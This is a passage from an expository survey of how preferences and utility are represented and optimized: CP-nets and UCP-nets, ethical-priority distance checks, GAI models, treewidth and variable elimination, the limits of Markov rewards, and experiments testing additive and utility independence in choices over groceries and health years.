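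*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) adds the missing numbers. In a UCP-net, utility is a sum with one term per attribute, and each term depends only on that attribute and its parents. For the care plan, the terms can be the scores from the restated sum: 2 points for consent, 3 for a companion, and 8 or −10 for treatment, depending on consent.

In a UCP-net, comparing two outcomes only requires adding up the terms of each, and finding the best outcome still takes only one sweep through the attributes, parents before children. A UCP-net avoids the usual difficulty of maximizing overlapping terms by requiring each attribute to dominate its children. When an attribute moves from a better level to a worse one, the loss in its own term must be at least as large as any gain this could cause in its children's terms. Without this requirement, the sweep could choose a level for a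 parent that turns out to be wrong once the children's terms are counted.

Consent meets this requirement because withdrawing it loses 2 points from its own term, and the treatment term either falls by 18 points or stays the same. Checking the requirement for an attribute means examining every combination of levels among the attribute, its parents, its children and its children's other parents, which is practical only if these groups are small. A quicker test compares the smallest difference an attribute's own term can make with the largest differences its children's terms can make. A network that passes this test always meets the requirement, but one that fails may meet it too. With the numbers above, the care-plan network fails because consent's own term makes a difference of 2 points, while the treatment term can make a difference of 10. If the analyst instead gives refusal −10 points,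 and gives 10 points for leaving a patient who refuses untreated and 0 for treating them, no plan's total changes, but the smallest difference for consent becomes 12 and the network passes.

Many utility functions cannot meet the requirement unless their attributes are changed. Suppose that asking an untreated patient for consent is a nuisance, so consent without treatment is worth −1 instead of 2. Whether consent is good now depends on treatment, and whether treatment is good still depends on consent. Neither attribute can come first, so after changing this one value, no acyclic CP-net or UCP-net fits. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman suggest merging such attributes, which here gives one attribute with four levels. They point out that enough merging makes any utility function fit, but the method saves work only if the merged attributes stay small.

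### Checking preferences against ethical priorities

Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable have proposed using CP-nets to keep an AI system's decisions within ethical limits. Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe the procedure in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*. One CP-net represents a person's preferences and another ethical priorities. If the distance between the two is below a threshold, the system acts on the person's preferences. If not, it works down the person's ranking until it finds a decision that is an acceptable compromise by a second threshold.

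In *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) calculate the distance used in this check by comparing how two networks rank pairs of outcomes. They count 1 for each pair the networks rank in opposite ways, and at least 0.5 but less than 1 for each pair that only one network ranks. They then divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one network ranks, which gives a distance between 0 and 1.

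This measure does not account for how serious a disagreement is. Suppose the care plan's CP-net represents the ethical priorities, and a relative shares them but wants treatment even if the patient refuses. The two networks rank two pairs in opposite ways, and five pairs are ranked in only one network. With a penalty of 0.5, the distance is 4.5/23, or about 0.20. Another patient shares all the priorities but would rather not have a companion. This reverses four pairs and leaves 12 ranked in only one network, so the distance is 10/28, or about 0.36. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would act on the relative's wish to treat a patient who refuses, but would look for a compromise with the patient who wants to be alone.

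The exact distance also takes a long time to compute, because the number of pairs grows exponentially. Loreggia and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can even decide whether the distance is zero, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time. They therefore propose two approximations that can be calculated from the tables in polynomial time. One converts both networks into complete rankings, using a shared order of the attributes, and measures how many pairs are reversed. The result depends on the order chosen. For the relative, it is 4/28 if treatment comes before companionship and 2/28 if it comes after. The other does not need a shared order.

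To test the approximations, the researchers randomly generated 1,000 CP-nets for each size from two to nine yes/no attributes, because they lacked data from real people. With nine attributes, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute per pair of networks, and the approximations took 27 milliseconds. The researchers also used each measure to decide which of two networks was closer to a third. The approximation with a shared order disagreed with the exact distance in about 9% of cases, and the other approximation did in about 13%. In the same year, the four researchers applied a neural network to the same problem in *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018).

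These experiments show that the approximations are fast and usually agree with the exact distance on random networks. They do not test whether the exact distance is a good measure of ethical disagreement, and the example of the relative suggests that it can be a poor one. Building the ethical network from people's judgements would at least give it a better foundation, and *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) does this with an extended form of CP-net.

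### Combining many people's networks

An ethical network usually has to represent more than one person's views. In *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025) look for a single CP-net that disagrees as little as possible with a group's individual networks. They count disagreements only over pairs of outcomes that differ in one attribute, so they can work on each attribute's table separately.

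Even so, the best combined table can be exponentially larger than the tables that go into it. Suppose three members of a hospital committee each have one condition for preferring treatment. One requires the patient's consent, another a second doctor's agreement, and the third the family's agreement. Each member's table has two rows. The combined table that disagrees least with theirs follows the majority, recommending treatment if at least two of the conditions hold, so it needs eight rows, one for each combination of conditions. With 21 members, each with a different condition, it would need more than two million rows.

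A simple alternative is to adopt whichever member's table disagrees least with the others. Ali and colleagues prove that if each preference depends on at most one other attribute, this method produces at most 4/3 as many disagreements as the best possible table. The committee of three reaches this limit. Across the eight combinations of conditions, any one member's table has a total of eight disagreements with the other two members' tables, while the majority table has six. When preferences can depend on more attributes, the method can produce up to about twice the minimum number of disagreements.

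Other researchers avoid building a combined network. One approach keeps every person's CP-net and takes a vote whenever a question arises, which means storing and searching all of them. Another takes a vote on each attribute in turn, parents first. Ali and colleagues report that voting attribute by attribute can produce paradoxical results, but not if everyone's network has the same arrows.

Minimizing disagreement also has a drawback for the committee, because under the majority table it would recommend treating a patient who refuses, as long as the second doctor and the family agree. Adopting the first member's table would protect the patient's right to refuse, but all three members' tables have the same number of disagreements, so the method does not favor that one.

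## How does the pattern of interactions decide whether the best outcome can be found?

A UCP-net works only if each attribute dominates its children. The generalized additive form (GAI) drops this requirement and keeps the sum. It sorts the attributes into groups Z₁, …, Zₘ, which may overlap, and writes utility as

u = f₁(Z₁) + … + fₘ(Zₘ),

where each term depends only on the attributes in its group. The care plan has one term for treatment and consent together and another for the companion. If every group contains a single attribute, the form is an ordinary sum. If one group contains all the attributes, the form assumes nothing.

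*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) credits Fishburn with introducing this form in 1967, along with the exact condition it requires. The person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the combinations within each group. In the care plan, it matters how often treatment and consent occur together, but not whether the patients who consent are also the ones with companions.

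### Reading independence from a graph

An interaction graph has a node for each attribute and an edge between any two attributes that share a term. Suppose the care plan also covers sedation, and its worth depends on whether the patient is treated. The graph then has an edge between consent and treatment and another between treatment and sedation, and the companion's node has no edges.

Once treatment is fixed, consent and sedation pass the coin-flip test, because no term contains both. This is conditional additive independence. Suppose X, Y and Z together cover all the attributes. Then X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z if they are additively independent at every fixed level of Z. This condition holds exactly when utility can be written as f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y).

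Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph in which X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z exactly when every path from X to Y passes through Z. In the example, the only path from consent to sedation runs through treatment. An analyst could in principle build such a graph by testing each pair of attributes and leaving out the edge between them if they pass the coin-flip test at every fixed combination of the others. The groups are the graph's maximal cliques. A maximal clique is a set of attributes that are all joined to one another, with no other attribute joined to all of them.

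This method can overlook some structure. Suppose utility is f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z). The graph joins every pair of attributes, so the method produces one term covering all three. With ten levels per attribute, that term needs a table of 1,000 numbers, while f, g and h together need only 300. Fishburn's condition covers this case, but Bacchus and Grove doubt that an analyst could reasonably look for it directly.

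A similar graph exists for utility functions that factor into products. *Expected Utility Networks* (La Mura and Shoham, 2013) defines two attributes as independent if changing one multiplies utility by the same factor whatever the level of the other. Separation in the graph again shows every such independence.

Overlapping sums also reduce the work of forecasting, because the optimizer needs the joint probabilities within each group but not across groups. Bacchus and Grove point out that if a forecasting model already tracks these probabilities, calculating the expected utility takes almost no extra computation.

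### Asking about a few attributes at a time

The terms of a GAI function have no meaning by themselves, so asking someone how much a term is worth has no definite answer, even if the term covers only a small group of attributes. In the extended care plan, treatment belongs to two groups, so an analyst could add 5 points for treatment to one term and subtract 5 from the other without changing the worth of any plan. Braziunas and Boutilier show that such a shift can even reverse which of two combinations scores higher within a term.

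Their solution starts from a default outcome, which can be any outcome the person finds easy to imagine. Before asking about a group of attributes, the analyst sets the group's neighbours to their default levels. The neighbours are all the attributes outside the group that share a term with at least one of its members. The analyst then asks the person what chance of getting the group's best combination, and otherwise its worst, would be as good as getting some intermediate combination for certain. The remaining attributes share no term with the group, so they can't affect the answer and nobody has to mention them.

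These answers give each group its own scale. To put the scales together, the analyst needs the worth of each group's best and worst combinations when everything else is at its default level. For m groups, that takes at most 2m questions about complete outcomes. The last step is to correct for double counting. With groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, and a superscript 0 for default levels,

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u(x₁, x₂, x₃⁰) + u(x₁⁰, x₂, x₃) − u(x₁⁰, x₂, x₃⁰).

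Braziunas and Boutilier tested local questions on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. The utility function had 13 terms, each covering at most five attributes, and 378 numbers in all. Their program asked simulated customers yes/no questions, always picking the one expected to improve the final choice most. Picking each question took about a second. After 50 questions, the utility lost by recommending the wrong car had fallen by at least half, whereas 100 random questions reduced it by 20% at best.

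The simulated customers never made mistakes, and the program had the correct groups of attributes from the start. Braziunas and Boutilier say that methods for discovering these groups are of primary importance, since their own method can't begin without the groups.

### Removing one attribute at a time

Once an analyst has the terms, the optimizer still has to find the best outcome. In their paper on UCP-nets, Boutilier and colleagues note that maximizing a GAI function requires a method called variable elimination, and that the amount of computation it needs depends on the function's structure.

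Suppose five friends, A to E, sit at a round table, and each orders either soup or salad. Neighbours like to share, so each neighbouring pair is worth 1 point if their dishes differ and 0 if they match. The interaction graph is a ring. The sweep used for CP-nets cannot start with any one friend, because each friend's best order depends on both neighbours.

Variable elimination removes one friend at a time and replaces that friend's terms with a new table. A shares terms only with B and E. If B and E order the same dish, A's best order is the other dish, which scores 2 points. If B and E differ, either order matches one of them and scores 1 point. The optimizer records these two results, along with A's best order in each case, and can then drop A from the problem.

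B now appears in the new table and in the term shared with C. If C and E differ, B should match E, which gives 2 points from the table and 1 for differing from C. If C and E match, B can do no better than 2. Removing C works the same way:

| Friend removed | New table covers | Points if they match | Points if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and E | 2 | 1 |
| B | C and E | 2 | 3 |
| C | D and E | 4 | 3 |

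Only D and E are left. Their term adds 1 point if they differ, so the best total is 4 whether they differ or not. To find a set of orders that scores 4, the optimizer works back through its records. If D and E both have soup, C should have salad, B soup and A salad. D and E are then the only neighbours with the same dish. An odd ring always has at least one such pair, so 5 points are impossible.

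With five friends, the method examines 30 combinations, only slightly fewer than the 32 possible sets of orders. With 30 friends, it examines 230 combinations, compared with 1,073,741,824 possible sets of orders, and the original and new tables have 235 entries in total.

### Treewidth

The saving depends on the size of the new tables. In the ring, none of them covers more than two attributes, however many friends there are. The treewidth of a graph is the number of attributes in the largest new table, using the order of removal that keeps this number smallest. The ring has a treewidth of 2, and a tree with at least two nodes has a treewidth of 1 because the optimizer can always remove an attribute that has only one neighbour.

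If there are n attributes with d levels each and the treewidth is w, variable elimination takes roughly

n × dʷ⁺¹

steps. Removing an attribute means trying all of its levels with every combination of up to w neighbours. The cost grows in proportion to the number of attributes but exponentially with the treewidth.

Carbonnel, Romero and Živný (2017), in *The complexity of general-valued CSPs seen from the other side*, credit Umberto Bertelé and Francesco Brioschi with the idea of treewidth, which Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour later rediscovered. They use a definition equivalent to the one based on elimination. Overlapping sets of attributes are arranged in a tree so that both ends of every edge of the graph appear together in some set, and the sets containing any given attribute form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest set, in an arrangement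 that keeps that largest set as small as possible.

The order of removal can greatly affect the size of the tables. Suppose the worth of each of 29 procedures depends on a patient's general consent but not on the other procedures. If the optimizer removes the procedures first, each new table covers only consent. If it removes consent first, it creates a table over all 29 procedures, with more than 500 million entries. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, although fast methods exist when the treewidth is small.

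Values can be hard to optimize even when each attribute interacts with only a few others. In a 10 by 10 grid of attributes, for example, each attribute interacts with at most four others, but the treewidth is 10. An optimizer working through the grid row by row has to keep track of a whole row of attributes, because each one still affects the row below.

With yes/no attributes, a grid of this size is still easy and takes about 205,000 steps. But a 60 by 60 grid has a treewidth of 60, even though each attribute still interacts with at most four others. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 260,000 years to complete the elimination. If the same 3,600 attributes formed a ring, it would need to check fewer than 30,000 combinations. The difficulty depends on whether fixing a few attributes at a time can cut the graph into pieces, which you can't tell by counting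 each attribute's neighbours.

### Why other methods cannot avoid the cost

Variable elimination is impractical when treewidth is large, and Martin Grohe proved that no cleverer method works in general for an important class of problems. In these problems, the optimizer has to satisfy a set of rules, each covering a limited number of attributes, and an attribute can have any number of levels. As Carbonnel and colleagues state the result, a family of interaction patterns is solvable in polynomial time exactly when its treewidth stays below some fixed limit after redundant parts of the patterns are removed. They extend this to maximizing or minimizing sums of terms, with a slightly different definition of redundancy.

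If the same symmetric rule scores every neighbouring pair in a grid, the optimizer only has to find the best pair of levels and alternate them like the colours of a chessboard. Optimizing the whole grid is then no harder than optimizing a single pair. If each pair can have its own rule, this shortcut no longer works.

The theorem assumes that FPT ≠ W[1], which plays a role similar to the better-known assumption that P ≠ NP. This assumption implies, for example, that the time needed to find k people who all know one another in a network of n people can't be some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of n.

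Many attributes have only two levels, and proofs that use attributes with ever more levels do not settle those cases. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) therefore studies yes/no variables. It shows that even for the easiest graphs of each treewidth, some choice of terms makes the computing time grow faster than any polynomial in the treewidth. The result applies to adding up a product of terms over all outcomes, as in calculating probabilities, rather than to finding the best outcome, though the proof turns a maximization problem into such a sum.

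This result assumes that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits, even with a different circuit for each input length. It also originally assumed the grid-minor hypothesis, which says that a graph contains a grid of a given size as a minor once its treewidth exceeds some polynomial in that size. Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved this hypothesis, so only the first assumption remains. Chandrasekaran and colleagues never needed the hypothesis for graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges.

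They also derived sharper bounds from the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. AI models refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI announced one refutation, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another, so the sharper bounds are no longer supported. The main results depend on weaker assumptions, which the refutations don't affect. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weaker hypothesis that implies slightly weaker versions of many other bounds.

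The new algorithms don't make practical problems easier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

### Terms that stay easy on dense graphs

The hardness results concern patterns of interaction when the terms can be anything, so a particular set of terms may be easy to maximize even if every attribute interacts with every other.

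This is true of yes/no attributes that are all complements. Two attributes are complements if their term satisfies

f(yes, yes) + f(no, no) ≥ f(yes, no) + f(no, yes).

In the coin-flip test, the person then either prefers the gamble that keeps the two attributes together or is indifferent. Treatment and consent are complements in the care plan.

If all 1,770 pairs among 60 attributes are complements, the treewidth is 59, but an optimizer can still find the best outcome in polynomial time. It builds a network with one terminal for "yes", another for "no" and a node for each attribute. The weights of the links to the terminals represent the attributes' individual merits, and the weight of each link between two attributes represents the points lost if their levels differ. The set of links that separates the two terminals with the smallest total weight gives the best outcome. Finding this set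 is the minimum cut problem, which has fast solution methods. A related method, submodular function minimization, can handle terms that cover more than two attributes.

The friends at the table are substitutes, because each pair prefers different dishes. In a ring of six, the optimizer could turn them into complements by swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" for every second friend. In a ring of five, the same swap leaves one pair as substitutes. On dense graphs with many such conflicts, maximization is NP-hard.

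Some utility terms involve every attribute but are still easy to optimize because they depend on the attributes in a simple way. Suppose each of 30 optional services has its own value to a patient, but receiving many tires the patient, so utility includes a penalty that depends on the number of services. For each number from 0 to 30, the best plan consists of that many of the most valuable services, so the optimizer needs to compare only 31 plans. It is also easy to find the best plan when plans are judged by their worst aspect, if choosing a level for one attribute doesn't limit the choices for the others. The optimizer can then choose the best level of each.

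Sometimes an approximate answer is available when an exact one is not. A function is submodular if an item adds less the more items are already present, as when a second translator is less useful than the first. Suppose a hospital can choose a fixed number of services, none of which does any harm, and their combined utility is submodular. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that repeatedly adding the service that helps most achieves at least 63% of the highest possible utility. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a higher percentage in general unless P = NP.

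Optimization also takes less computation when the terms ignore some differences between levels. If a treatment comes in five brands that differ in price but interact with other attributes in the same way, the optimizer can pick the cheapest brand in advance and then decide only whether to use the treatment. *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues, 2026) studies sums built from a fixed set of finite terms, where each attribute can also have any individual scores. It proves that in the NP-hard cases, the number of steps needed is essentially cʷ, where w is the treewidth and c is the number of levels left after merging those that interact alike. With a treewidth of 10, merging five levels into two reduces this from 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. No method can replace c with a smaller number unless a hypothesis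 that has survived the recent refutations is false.

### Adding up reward over time

Attributes can also describe the same thing at different times. In *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, Shoham (2013) gives the example of attributes that stand for the days of the week, whose rewards add up to the utility of the week. Health economists make a similar assumption when they add up the value of years of life.

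Reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn how to act, usually relies on this assumption. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the program takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The program tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, often discounting later ones. A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current state and action.

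Drawn as a graph, the states form a chain, since each step interacts directly only with the next. Suppose a patient recovers over 30 days. Each day the patient has one of five levels of strength and either exercises or rests. The optimizer starts with the last day and finds the better action for each level of strength. It records the results in a table of five values. For the day before, it adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next day's strength, and it continues in this way to the first day. Without discounting, each step calculates

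Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)],

where Vₜ(s) is the highest expected total from day t onwards.

This method, called backward induction, is variable elimination starting from the end of the chain, except that the optimizer averages over chance events instead of choosing them. There are over a billion ways to exercise or rest over 30 days, but the calculation involves only about 1,500 combinations. However, the chain reduces only the work that comes from having many days. If the patient's state consisted of 30 yes/no attributes, each day's table would still have over a billion entries.

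### Goals that no sum of rewards can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximizing an expected sum of rewards can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treats this as holding under certain conditions and tries to specify them. One consequence, according to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that rewards can't represent incomparable or incommensurable goals.

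Markov rewards cannot express some simple goals. Suppose a patient should go for exactly one walk a day, either in the morning or in the evening. The two states are morning and evening, and each has one reward for walking and one for resting. The total for walking only in the morning plus the total for walking only in the evening equals the total for walking twice plus the total for not walking at all, because both sums contain the same four rewards. So if both one-walk plans are the best possible, walking twice and not walking at all must be just as good. The coin-flip test checks the same equality between sums.

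In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or shows that none exists. They applied it to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies may not resemble the goals people have, so these proportions do not show how often the problem arises in practice.

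In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) set a stricter requirement, that a reward rank all policies correctly. They consider goals that combine several rewards, such as pain relief and alertness. A single Markov reward can express such a goal only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out maximizing whichever total is lower, giving one reward absolute priority, and maximizing one while keeping another above a threshold. A Markov reward also cannot express a general aversion to risk, such as preferring a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0.

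The result depends on what counts as expressing a goal. Skalse and Abate point out that if it only means making one particular policy optimal, a Markov reward can always do so for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter standard, which also requires the reward to rank imperfect policies, because optimizers in complex environments rarely find the best one.

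*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that combining goals with different time horizons causes another problem. Suppose a patient's comfort and mobility count equally today, but each day of delay multiplies the weight of comfort by 0.5 and that of mobility by 0.9. After five days, mobility will count about 19 times as much as comfort. A reward that depends only on the patient's condition can't reflect this shift. If the optimizer instead reset the weights to equal each day, it would keep abandoning its earlier plans.

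Defenders of summed reward usually argue that when it fails to capture a preference, the designer has left something out of the state. If the evening state records whether the patient has already walked, the reward can favour a walk only when the patient hasn't had one. If the state includes the number of days since the plan began, the reward can change the weights on comfort and mobility over time. The reward can also express an aversion to risk if the state includes the total so far and the program receives its reward at the end.

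But recording more makes the problem larger. Recording whether the patient walked on each of 30 days multiplies the number of states by more than a billion. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning. Summaries add fewer states, since the number of walks in 30 days has only 31 possible values, but three such counts together multiply the number of states by 29,791. In the interaction graph, a recorded fact connects early days to late ones, so every table in between has to include it.

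Recording the past doesn't solve the problem for every goal. Suppose there is one dose of a drug for two patients who need it equally, and the goal is to make the lower of their expected benefits as high as possible. Tossing a coin is better than giving the dose to either patient outright, because it gives both a chance. But the expected reward from tossing a coin is the average of the rewards from the two choices, so it can't be higher than both. To make the coin toss the best option, the designer would have to reward the toss itself.

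Skalse and Abate also discuss goals that depend on what could have happened, such as always being able to return to the starting point. A complete record of where a robot has been does not show whether it could have gone back. A designer who knows the environment may be able to work out which states allow a return and penalize the others, but those penalties could be wrong in another environment. Abel and colleagues prove that some goals can be expressed by a different reward function in each of several environments, but not by one reward function that works in all of them.

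## Do people's choices pass tests of additive and utility independence?

A sum can express someone's goals only if their preferences among gambles fit a certain pattern. Researchers have tested for that pattern by offering people gambles involving groceries, money and years of life. The results need careful interpretation because people can fail these tests for reasons that have little to do with their values. They give imprecise answers, react to how a question is asked, and often don't weigh probabilities as expected utility theory requires.

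### Gambles over gasoline and beef

Von Winterfeldt's 1976 experiment involved 18 students and staff at the University of Southern California. The prizes were gasoline and ground beef, and subjects knew they would play some of the gambles for real. In each of two sessions they answered 45 questions, choosing between two gambles and stating a cash value for each.

One question compared two coin flips. The first paid 16 gallons of gasoline on heads and five pounds of beef on tails, while the second paid nothing on heads and both prizes on tails. Both offer an even chance of the gasoline and an even chance of the beef, so additive independence requires indifference between them. Subjects preferred the first, balanced gamble in 83% of their answers and the second in 3%. When the same pair appeared in reverse order, they chose the balanced gamble 72% of the time. They preferred balanced gambles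 less often, 53% to 59% of the time, when every result included at least five pounds of beef. On average, subjects valued the balanced gambles between $0.57 and $1.36 more than the others.

This preference is called multivariate risk aversion or, in more recent work, correlation aversion, meaning a dislike of good results coming together and bad results coming together. Of the 18 subjects, 15 valued the gambles in the order this preference implies. They explained that they wanted to win something either way, and they kept to their choices when told that the chances of each prize were identical across the gambles. One subject, who had worked out how the questions were constructed and thought the stakes too small to matter, was indifferent every time, but preferred the balanced gambles in a later session with amounts ten times as large.

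Gasoline and beef do not obviously reduce each other's value, and the preference for balance seems to have had little to do with how subjects valued the two together. Eight of the 18 subjects valued guaranteed bundles at roughly the sum of their parts. Across all 18, departures from such sums were almost uncorrelated with the strength of the preference for balance. In an earlier experiment by von Winterfeldt, an additive model also fitted people's choices among guaranteed apartments, but their choices among gambles violated additive independence.

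### A bias that no model explains

For other questions in the 1976 experiment, each subject first stated how many gallons of gasoline, received for certain, would be as good as a coin flip between 16 gallons and none. Later questions offered these two options again, usually with some beef added to both. In answering these later questions, subjects preferred the certain gasoline 67% of the time and the coin flip 11% of the time.

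The beef may not have changed how people felt about the gasoline, even though this result looks like a failure of independence. Some questions added no beef and only repeated a comparison that the subject had already declared a tie, yet subjects chose the certain amount in 80% of their answers to those questions. No additive, multiplicative or other standard model can explain why people prefer one of two options they have just called equal.

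Von Winterfeldt considers whether subjects started from the average prize of the coin flip and adjusted too little for their dislike of risk. This would explain the bias in cautious subjects but predicts the opposite bias in those who like risk. In interviews, several subjects said they would resolve the inconsistency by changing the amount they first stated. Whatever the cause, an analyst who builds a utility function from such amounts may be relying on answers that people would revise.

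The preference for balance cannot come from this bias, because the questions that revealed it did not use matched amounts. They relied only on the fact that winning 16 gallons on heads is as good as winning 16 gallons on tails. Random error is not a good explanation either, because subjects reversed only 8% of their choices between sessions, and random errors would not favour the balanced gamble by 83% to 3%.

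The evidence on utility independence was less clear. If utility independence holds, adding the same guaranteed amount of beef to both options should not affect a choice about gasoline. The average preference for the certain gasoline grew from $0.83 with no beef to $1.53 with ten pounds, but this increase was not statistically significant. When the two goods swapped roles, the preference grew from $0.53 to $1.76, a statistically significant increase. Because the matching bias affected the same questions, von Winterfeldt did not consider utility independence conclusively rejected.

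### The sum or the expectation?

The coin-flip test assumes that people maximize expected utility. If they do not, someone whose utility is a perfect sum can still fail it. Suppose gasoline and beef are worth one point each to a pessimistic person who gives the better result of any coin flip a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5. A flip between both prizes and nothing is then worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 points. A flip between gasoline and beef is worth 1 point, because the person gets one point either way. The person therefore prefers the balanced gamble, even though neither good affects the worth of the other. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, show more generally that, for rewards received at two dates, people with additive utility prefer the balanced gamble whenever they give the better result of a coin flip a weight below one half.

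Von Winterfeldt's subjects may have been reasoning this way. The experiment also tested expected utility separately, which requires people comparing two gambles to ignore any result the gambles share. Violations in that test seemed to come largely from the matching bias, which is some evidence that the problem was in adding utilities rather than in taking their expectation. But the bias was strong enough to have hidden a moderate failure of expected utility.

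If people's utility is additive and they only misjudge probabilities, an optimizer that maximizes the expected sum might serve them better than one that copies their choices. But if they want to be sure of getting something whatever happens, that sum leaves out part of what they value.

### Adding up years of health

Health economists rely heavily on adding up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They multiply each year of life by a weight for its quality, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. Ten years at 0.7 followed by five years in full health make 12 QALYs, if later years are not discounted. Adding years this way assumes that health in one period does not change the worth of health in another.

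When health stays the same for life, the QALY formula can also be described with two attributes, quality of life and length of life, and utility is their product. A QALY is therefore additive across years but not across quality and length. Tests of these two descriptions use different conditions.

For constant health, one relevant condition is utility independence. For example, someone who prefers 12 more years of life for certain to an even chance of 5 or 25 should make the same choice whether they would spend those years in full health or with chronic back pain. Another condition is constant proportional tradeoff, which means that people would give up the same fraction of their remaining life for better health, however long that life is. *The validity of QALYs* (Bleichrodt and Johannesson, 1997) tested both conditions with 80 students in Stockholm and 92 in Rotterdam. Only 23 of the 172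 satisfied utility independence exactly, 39 satisfied constant proportional tradeoff, and 10 satisfied both.

These students were unfamiliar with the health states and the questions, so few could be expected to give exactly consistent answers. After allowing for imprecision, the researchers estimated that the preferences of up to 130 students satisfied utility independence, up to 155 satisfied constant proportional tradeoff and up to 118 satisfied both. These are upper estimates, because a test that allows for imprecise answers also misses small but real violations. The proportion of students whose preferences satisfied utility independence could therefore be anywhere between 13% and 76%. Comparisons of each student's own answers rejected utility independence for the sample as a whole, but comparisons between different groups of students, which may have lacked statistical power, did not.

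Failures of expected utility could also explain some violations in such experiments. Filko reports that many studies that assumed expected utility found violations of the QALY model for constant health, but that Jason Doctor and colleagues found none in 2004 after accounting for departures from expected utility.

### Health that changes

Most people's health varies over their lives, so additivity over time is the more important assumption in practice. Researchers at first tested it by asking people to value a whole sequence of health states and comparing the answer with the sum of their values for the separate states. The results were mixed, and Filko explains that they are hard to interpret because the comparison requires an assumption about how people discount the future. Many of the studies also used the standard gamble, which asks what risk of a bad outcome someone would accept to escape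 a given health state and tends to produce utilities that are too high. This error affects the value of the whole sequence once, but it is added again for each separate state in the sum, so the sum can exceed the value of the whole even if preferences are additive.

Testing the independence conditions directly avoids these problems. Filko reports that Jonathan Treadwell's 1998 study generally supported preferential independence between periods. In 2007, Anne Spencer and Angela Robinson found support for utility independence in six of eight tests, using sequences of five five-year periods and health states that ranged from normal health to death. Both conditions are weaker than additivity. In a 2003 test that assumed expected utility, Spencer examined a condition strong enough to imply the QALY model and found that individuals violated it, but in no systematic pattern.

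Han Bleichrodt and Martin Filko designed their 2008 study, reprinted in Filko's thesis, to avoid this assumption. They interviewed 60 students in Rotterdam and analysed the answers of 57. Each option was a gamble between two 60-year lives, each divided into three 20-year periods. Each period was spent in one of four health states, ranging from full health to moderate pain, some anxiety, and some difficulty with self-care and usual activities.

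In the first test, one option guaranteed moderate pain and anxiety for the first 20 years. The other gave full health in those years with probability p and the worst of the four states otherwise. Both options offered the same chances for the second period and the same state in the third. A computer program varied p until it found the point where the student switched from one option to the other. Later, it repeated the procedure with better prospects in the second period, again the same in both options. If V is the value of a state in the first period and w is the weight the student gives to probability p, additivity requires

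w[V(full) − V(moderate)] = (1 − w)[V(moderate) − V(worst)]

at the switching point. The second and third periods have dropped out, so p should be the same both times. This holds whatever weight the student gives to each probability, since the better life has probability p in every gamble.

The group's answers supported additivity. In all three tests, the median values of p were close, and no difference was statistically significant. The group also passed three of four tests of utility independence.

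This robustness limited what the tests could detect. For the weights to cancel, the students had to agree on which of the two lives in each gamble was better, so the researchers made one life at least as good as the other in every period. Good periods therefore always came together. No gamble offered the balance that von Winterfeldt's subjects preferred, and the tests could easily miss a moderate preference of that kind. Suppose someone values two periods at v₁ + v₂ − 0.5v₁v₂, which makes an improvement from the worst state to full health worth 31% less if the other period is spent in full health. With the standard values for the four states, and if this person weighted probabilities correctly, their answers in the first test would be about 41% and 44%. The same interaction would make even less difference in the other two tests. The study had enough subjects to detect an average difference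 of eight percentage points, so its results are evidence against very strong interactions between periods but not against one of this size.

### Why the average can pass when individuals fail

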